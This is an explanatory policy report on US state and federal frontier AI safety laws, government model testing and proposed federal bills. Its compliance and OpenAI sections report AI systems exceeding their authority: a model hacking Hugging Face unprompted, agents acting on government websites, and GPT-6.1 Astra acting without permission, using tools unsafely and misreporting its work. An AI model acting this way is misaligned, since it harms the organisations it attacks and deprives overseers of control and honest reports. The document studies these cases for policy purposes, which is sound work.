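Industry groups criticized the act as vague and heavy on paperwork. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the protocol would create "layers of busy work," according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Hochul echoed the complaint about vagueness, writing in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

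Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after getting legislators to agree to rewrite it. The final deal resulted from a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, according to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53, dropping the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the provisions on replicable test records and court orders. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

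The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), follows California's steps almost word for word, with some additions. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" the topic. The difference could matter in court, because a page of general principles might satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend as detailed.

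New York is also setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, naming their major owners and a contact person, and must split the office's costs. The penalty for operating in New York without a current statement is $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations, including ones that require companies to publish or report more information, but the attorney general still brings lawsuits over frameworks and release reports.

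### Illinois SB 315

Illinois passed its law by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the signing date as July 7.

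In Illinois, the framework covers the same ten topics as in California. Companies must put the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare many models at once. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires annual independent audits. As in New York, large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives the filings, and only the attorney general can sue over frameworks, reports and audits. The maximum penalties match New York's.

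The Illinois act and its release report requirement take effect on January 1, 2027, but the General Assembly delayed the duty to have a framework until January 1, 2028. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems in practice, because California already requires the same company to have a framework if it does business there.

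Here are the two stricter texts next to the three laws that survived:

| Text | Bans unreasonably risky release | Replicable test records | Public report for each new model | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
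| RAISE Act as amended | No | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | No | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 |

### Other state action in 2026

Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. No fourth state appears to have passed one as of early December 2026. Utah's HB 286 failed after the White House opposed it.

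In the fall, California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order to speed up the state's AI oversight, including research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state's other recent AI laws include SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots, and SB 867, on toys with built-in chatbots. Both address harm to individual children and leave SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk unchanged.

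### Compliance and enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have a record. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that the major companies had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Senator Scott Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, and described the bill as a way to turn those commitments into law and put competitors on an equal footing. For these companies, the main change in January 2026 was that ignoring their own published plans became illegal.

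The first serious test of SB 53 came when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on its own initiative. OpenAI disclosed the incident and called it the first of its kind. SB 53 did not cover it, and Wiener called that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

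The duty to follow a framework might still apply to the hack. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI committed to particular controls in its framework and then skipped them, it would have violated the law even though nobody was injured. If the framework was vague about controls, there would be little to enforce.

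California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office described this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers only to the industry's compliance with "California laws" and doesn't mention SB 53. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations and published its findings. In the week before the subpoena, the company had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

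California Attorney General Rob Bonta was watching both Anthropic and OpenAI "very closely," according to Cheng (2026) in *Rob Bonta*. His office had begun building its own AI expertise early in the year through a new oversight program, Mediafax reported in *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. It needs that expertise because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and judging whether a company followed a technical safety plan takes people who understand the tests.

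On November 17, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). SB 53 prohibits deceptive safety claims only if they concern catastrophic risk or a company's framework. Public nuisance, a much older legal doctrine, covers a far wider range of harms. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state has little financial reason to build a large case on that law alone. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far.

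### What compliance might cost

Companies that already test their models and publish the results should face modest extra costs. Suppose a large developer needs ten full-time employees to maintain the framework, write the release reports and check that everyone follows the plan. At $400,000 each, including benefits, they cost $4 million a year, and lawyers add $1 million, for a total of $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

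These assumptions exclude the tests themselves, which could cost far more. But SB 53 lets each company choose its tests, which makes much of that expense voluntary. The three laws overlap enough that one framework, written to New York's "in detail" standard, could probably satisfy all three. Illinois will add the cost of an annual audit. A smaller frontier developer could complete California's seven-item report in about a day.

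If compliance does cost $5 million a year, it costs more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. A company that cared only about money might then save money by paying the fine, at least until the attorney general proved several violations. Most large developers have stronger reasons than the fine to comply, including their reputation with customers and the risk that a broken promise will be used as evidence in a much bigger lawsuit.

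### Paper compliance or enforceable promises

Critics of the California approach worry that companies will produce polished documents that change little about how they build models. In November 2025, when some in Washington were considering SB 53 as a model for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*. The group preferred New York's original bill because it required reasonable protections and prohibited unreasonably risky releases, which would have given the public some recourse against careless companies. New York dropped both rules in spring 2026.

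Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the stricter rules were also vague. Nobody knew exactly what an "unreasonable risk" was, and a company might have found out only by losing in court. Under SB 53, a company writes its own rules, so it knows in advance what it must do. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two states have since copied most of it.

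This defense is fair where frameworks are specific. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, the attorney general can ask for the test results and their dates. If it promises only to "apply appropriate mitigations," the standard is vague again, now in the company's own wording, and a judge would have trouble finding a violation unless the company did nothing.

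The attorney general also gets less information under SB 53 than under the stricter bills. SB 1047 would have given that office access to the full safety protocol on request and made companies keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests. SB 53 makes companies keep whatever they redact from published documents, but it has no similar right of access, so the office has to rely on its general investigative powers, such as the subpoena power it used on OpenAI. Requiring companies to keep their test records would help a great deal, without the state having to decide which models are safe enough.

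Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants agencies to be able to set minimum safety measures and update them as industry practice improves. Among the three states, New York's new office comes closest to having this power. It can require companies to submit their frameworks and publish more about incidents, which would make thin plans easier to spot. But its express power to add requirements covers only reporting and publication, so setting minimum safety measures would probably require another act of the legislature.

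## Voluntary federal testing before release

California, New York and Illinois let companies choose their own safety tests. Federal officials also test frontier models, often before public release, but only under voluntary agreements. The government has expanded this testing since 2024.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

After Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute had no power to demand a company's model, so it negotiated for access. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both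 companies.

That November the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings in experts from other agencies to help test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The first members included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

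The institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained about "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. But CAISI kept the institute's basic job of testing models by agreement with their developers.

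On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major frontier labs were now taking part, though its count leaves out Meta.

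CAISI has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI has about $15 million this year, $5 million of it from a loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

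### What a government evaluation involves

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with hacking would otherwise score close to zero on a hacking test, even if it had the skills and an attacker could get around the refusals.

Evaluators then give the model tasks whose outcomes they can check, such as answering a science question or breaking into a test computer. For longer tasks, they connect it to software tools and limit how much text it can process, so that a model can't score higher just by working longer. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developer decides what to do about the results.

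CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is a good example of the method. CAISI (2026) tested it in April on nine benchmarks, which it had chosen without looking at the results. Two of them were non-public, so developers were unlikely to have trained their models on the questions. Some of the scores were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
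| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting software in another language (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 math contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should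 succeed about 93% of the time. This is only an average, since DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on the math contest but did less than half as well on hacking.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose them.

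On July 23, 2026, the British and American institutes published a second evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which looked only at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier. In one test, the institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measured how far it could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

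In the other test, models attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real network should be harder to break into. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to make the model's weights public within four days of the report.

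The Kimi K3 report came out about six weeks after the reported ban on publishing. Perhaps the ban covers only American models, or officials made an exception.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, added a second route for government testing, led by the NSA. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity and came after officials became alarmed at how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws.

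The process starts when the NSA director uses the classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." Before deciding, the director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the government and the developer choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, before attackers can use it.

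Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on September 1. Under the order, the government could have the model from August 2, 30 days earlier. The 30 days lead up to this first outside release, and the public release could come weeks later. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that hands over its model on August 30 would still meet the order's terms.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something dangerous. Under Section 3(c), it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to block a release, but they keep their powers under other laws. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

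The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the public gets no chance to comment on the classified threshold. The NSA helps set that threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centers check the evaluations, since these centers already handle classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to the best models is commercially valuable and the order sets no criteria for who gets it.

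### The draft that Trump shelved

Trump had been due to sign a nearly identical order on May 21, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted," and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

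The main change was to the review period. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Ninety days can be longer than the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, less than 90 days later.

Little else changed. Both versions denied any licensing power, though some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI." The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that its own Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had got his way on the delay but "lost the war," since Trump signed practically the same document. That seems right about the text, but if companies take the full period each time, cutting it by two-thirds makes a large difference to how much the government can test.

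### The unpublished August framework

On August 3, two days after the order's deadline, the White House announced that it had finished the detailed framework for these reviews, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

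Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments and the developer's employees have limited access. The limit on employee access could matter a great deal, because companies often use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, a period that most proposals for pre-release testing ignore.

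Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt. Some people think this helps the smaller companies that make them, since they avoid the review. But the companies worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved," and complain that a handful of large firms are shaping the rules in private. Both effects are plausible. A hospital might well pay extra for a model the government has reviewed, even if the review covered only hacking and the hospital will never see the results.

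The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. This makes little practical difference, because a Chinese company is unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA, and CAISI can test these models after release. The exemption matters more for an American company that publishes its weights, since it can't recall them if a later test reveals a problem.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials have a reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models on them and hostile governments could learn which attacks the NSA fears. But those risks don't justify hiding the eligibility rules, the timetable or the procedure for choosing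 trusted partners.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Musk and Zuckerberg signed for xAI and Meta, as did Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

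1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
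4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The layers resemble how banks and public companies check their accounts, with staff, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee each reviewing the previous group's work. This can catch a careless team, but it works less well if the company's leaders want to take the risk, because they hire the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no official auditor or common testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

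The accord also has no penalties or legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding," according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Several signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. The accord was a bigger change for the administration. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience," and officials had distrusted outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction.

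State law could give some of these promises legal force. If a large developer writes the four layers into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, skipping the outside audit would violate SB 53. A company can avoid this by leaving the accord out of its framework.

### Jay Clayton's task force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force." Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence." The force's charter calls for plans to deal with AI threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture," according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*.

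The task force first met on October 15. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a working group on carrying out the accord, and Sacks leads a study of AI's risks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Three committees handle incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the count starts from Trump's announcement or the first meeting.

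MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat." But the government has no legally enforceable accord. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and they would have to rely on existing laws.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra

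The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, Astra sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

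This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch date because of a bad test result, even when no law requires it to. It is much weaker evidence for the government's programs, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and the problems they found would probably not show up on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. Its agents had hacked other organizations, its chief executive had just joined calls for a slower pace, and California was investigating.

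OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Dangerous skills are a harder test of voluntary restraint, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is more useful to paying customers as well as to criminals. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, the model can find new flaws and attack secure systems without human help. UK AISI also found that model more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

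A company changing or delaying a model because of what officials found would be better evidence for government testing. There is some evidence of this kind for Britain. Transformer found that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have contributed in ways that the companies didn't publish. In the US, companies know that the government has taken a competitor's models off the market, so it's hard to tell how much of their cooperation is voluntary.

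### The case for voluntary rules and the reply

The administration's main argument is that the US is competing with China. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the race would have no second place, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Clayton argues that the risks are greater if another country gets there first, and that the US can deal with them better if it is ahead. He also thinks that consumer protection and product liability laws already cover harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

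Another argument for voluntary agreements is that CAISI and the companies can rewrite them in weeks when models change, while Congress might take years to amend a statute. Companies also have less reason to hide things from a tester that can't punish them.

The China argument is weaker against a short review than against a pause. CAISI estimated in the spring that the US lead was about eight months, so a 30-day review would use up at most an eighth of it. The actual loss should be smaller, because the developer can keep working on its next model while the release is delayed. A 90-day review, or one that officials could extend indefinitely, would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

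Liability law also has limits, because it applies only after somebody has been hurt, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. Clayton has compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. That comparison favors compulsory testing, because an airliner needs a federal certificate before it can carry passengers.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, complained that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has the opposite worry and calls the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. They could both be right. A company that ignores the program faces no penalty under it. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse a request, and it has no published rule to cite if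 officials ask for too much.

Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned." The accord's signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify" their commitments over time. Clayton's task force is considering whether to require companies to report incidents.

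## Federal bills that would make testing compulsory

AI companies can now legally refuse testing by CAISI or the NSA. Several senators and the head of Anthropic want to make testing compulsory. Their proposals differ most on whether a bad test result could stop a release.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has staff with security clearances and experience with dangerous technology.

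Every developer of such a system would have to take part. On request, developers would also have to give the department the materials it needs, which could include code, training data, model weights and training details. The bill has no financial threshold, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A startup that heavily adapts a downloaded frontier model would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI, although California's law probably exempts the startup.

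The department would use the tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Testers would try to get past the safeguards with methods at least as good as those the department expects from real attackers. Adverse incidents include loss of control, deception of the people running the system, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. Other parts of the definition would be very hard to test, such as significant harm to labor markets, which nobody can measure by examining one model in a laboratory. Chatbots also act against their instructions every day, and the definition counts any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss of control.

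A developer would have to take part in the testing and supply what the department had asked for before releasing a system, but the bill sets no pass mark and no deadline for finishing the tests. If a model did badly, the developer would get a formal report on the risks and could still release the model immediately. The department could probably delay a release by asking for more material, since the developer would be in violation until it complied.

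The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum. A 30-day violation would cost at least $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so only a fine well above the minimum would hurt it much.

The sponsors meant the program to help Congress decide on permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, including any licensing it thought necessary. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) called the program a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. That description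 is fair because a department that holds a company's model weights and can delay its releases has a lot of influence even without a veto.

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, appears to have borrowed the program for a much broader draft Senate bill. One title of her draft has the same headings on compulsory participation, penalties and an evaluation program.

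### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner tried to get his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner's bill is separate from the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which has a similar name and was introduced exactly a year earlier. The Senate can still pass Warner's bill, but he would now need floor time and probably 60 votes.

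Cruz was backing a different AI safety bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Around the same time, he said he wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws" (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). These preferences probably explain the objection better than general opposition to safety laws would.

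Warner called the bill that Cruz was backing well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents afterwards, and said "we can't wait to have an incident," according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. A draft from Senate negotiators that month did include a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected.

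### Warner's 21-day rule

Warner had introduced another testing bill in the Senate in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers any model that has, or "could be modified to exhibit," strong abilities at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would work out how to test for these abilities.

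As with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a bad result would not stop a release. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how a company could dispute the results.

A company that broke the access rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A company that had already published its weights could not withdraw the model. The fine would also run until the company had received the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to write it, so a company that missed the 21-day requirement could be fined for the agency's delays.

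Sen. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act provides for testing, but most of it deals with sexual images of children and fake intimate images of adults, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on October 7, 2026. She has chaired the committee before and could do so again in January. The framework has no legislative text, and a committee aide told Roll Call that it might become more than one bill.

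NIST would set safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, with closer review of systems that have dangerous abilities or can improve themselves. Government and outside experts would test these models continuously. Before a model is released, independent auditors would check that its developer had met the federal standards, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need.

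The aide suggested that government experts would be best at testing whether AI models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division makes sense because weapons details are secret and many people who study deceptive models work outside government.

Cantwell has not decided what happens to a company that fails an audit, but her aide said penalties could be civil or criminal. Her framework still goes well beyond a bill she co-sponsored earlier in 2026, which would have had NIST's AI center write voluntary testing standards.

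### Amodei's five rules

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. His five rules, as described by InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), are:

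1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. **Evaluators inside companies.** They would have about the same access as employees.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
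5. **Safety thresholds.** If a model's abilities passed certain limits and the safeguards had not kept up, the government could block further training or release.

The waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend, is the most unusual part. AI models already write much of the code at leading companies, and each model could help build a better one faster than people can check the results. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exception for safety research.

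Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected that the plan depends on a regulator whom nobody has "aligned" and lets big companies write rules that shut out competitors. His first point is good, because a law would need to limit how long officials can hold a model and provide a way to appeal. His second is less convincing for the waiting period, which most disadvantages the company with the best new model.

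Other critics think Amodei's rules are too weak. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill against models that can improve themselves. The bill would apply until other federal safeguards are in place.

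Here are the four testing proposals side by side:

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Could a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy Department | No set time | No |
| Warner's July bill | NSA | At least 21 days' access before release | No |
| Cantwell | Government and outside experts | Continuously, with an audit before release | Probably |
| Amodei | Government or licensed testers | Before release | Yes |

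### One model, from the end of training to release

Amodei's plan is the strictest of the four. Suppose the plan is in force with a 90-day waiting period, and a company finishes training a model on March 1. The audit and test times below are assumptions.

| Date | What happens | What could cause a delay |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Training ends and the 90 days begin | |
| March 15 | Auditors finish checking the risk assessment, and staff start using the model | The auditors want more evidence |
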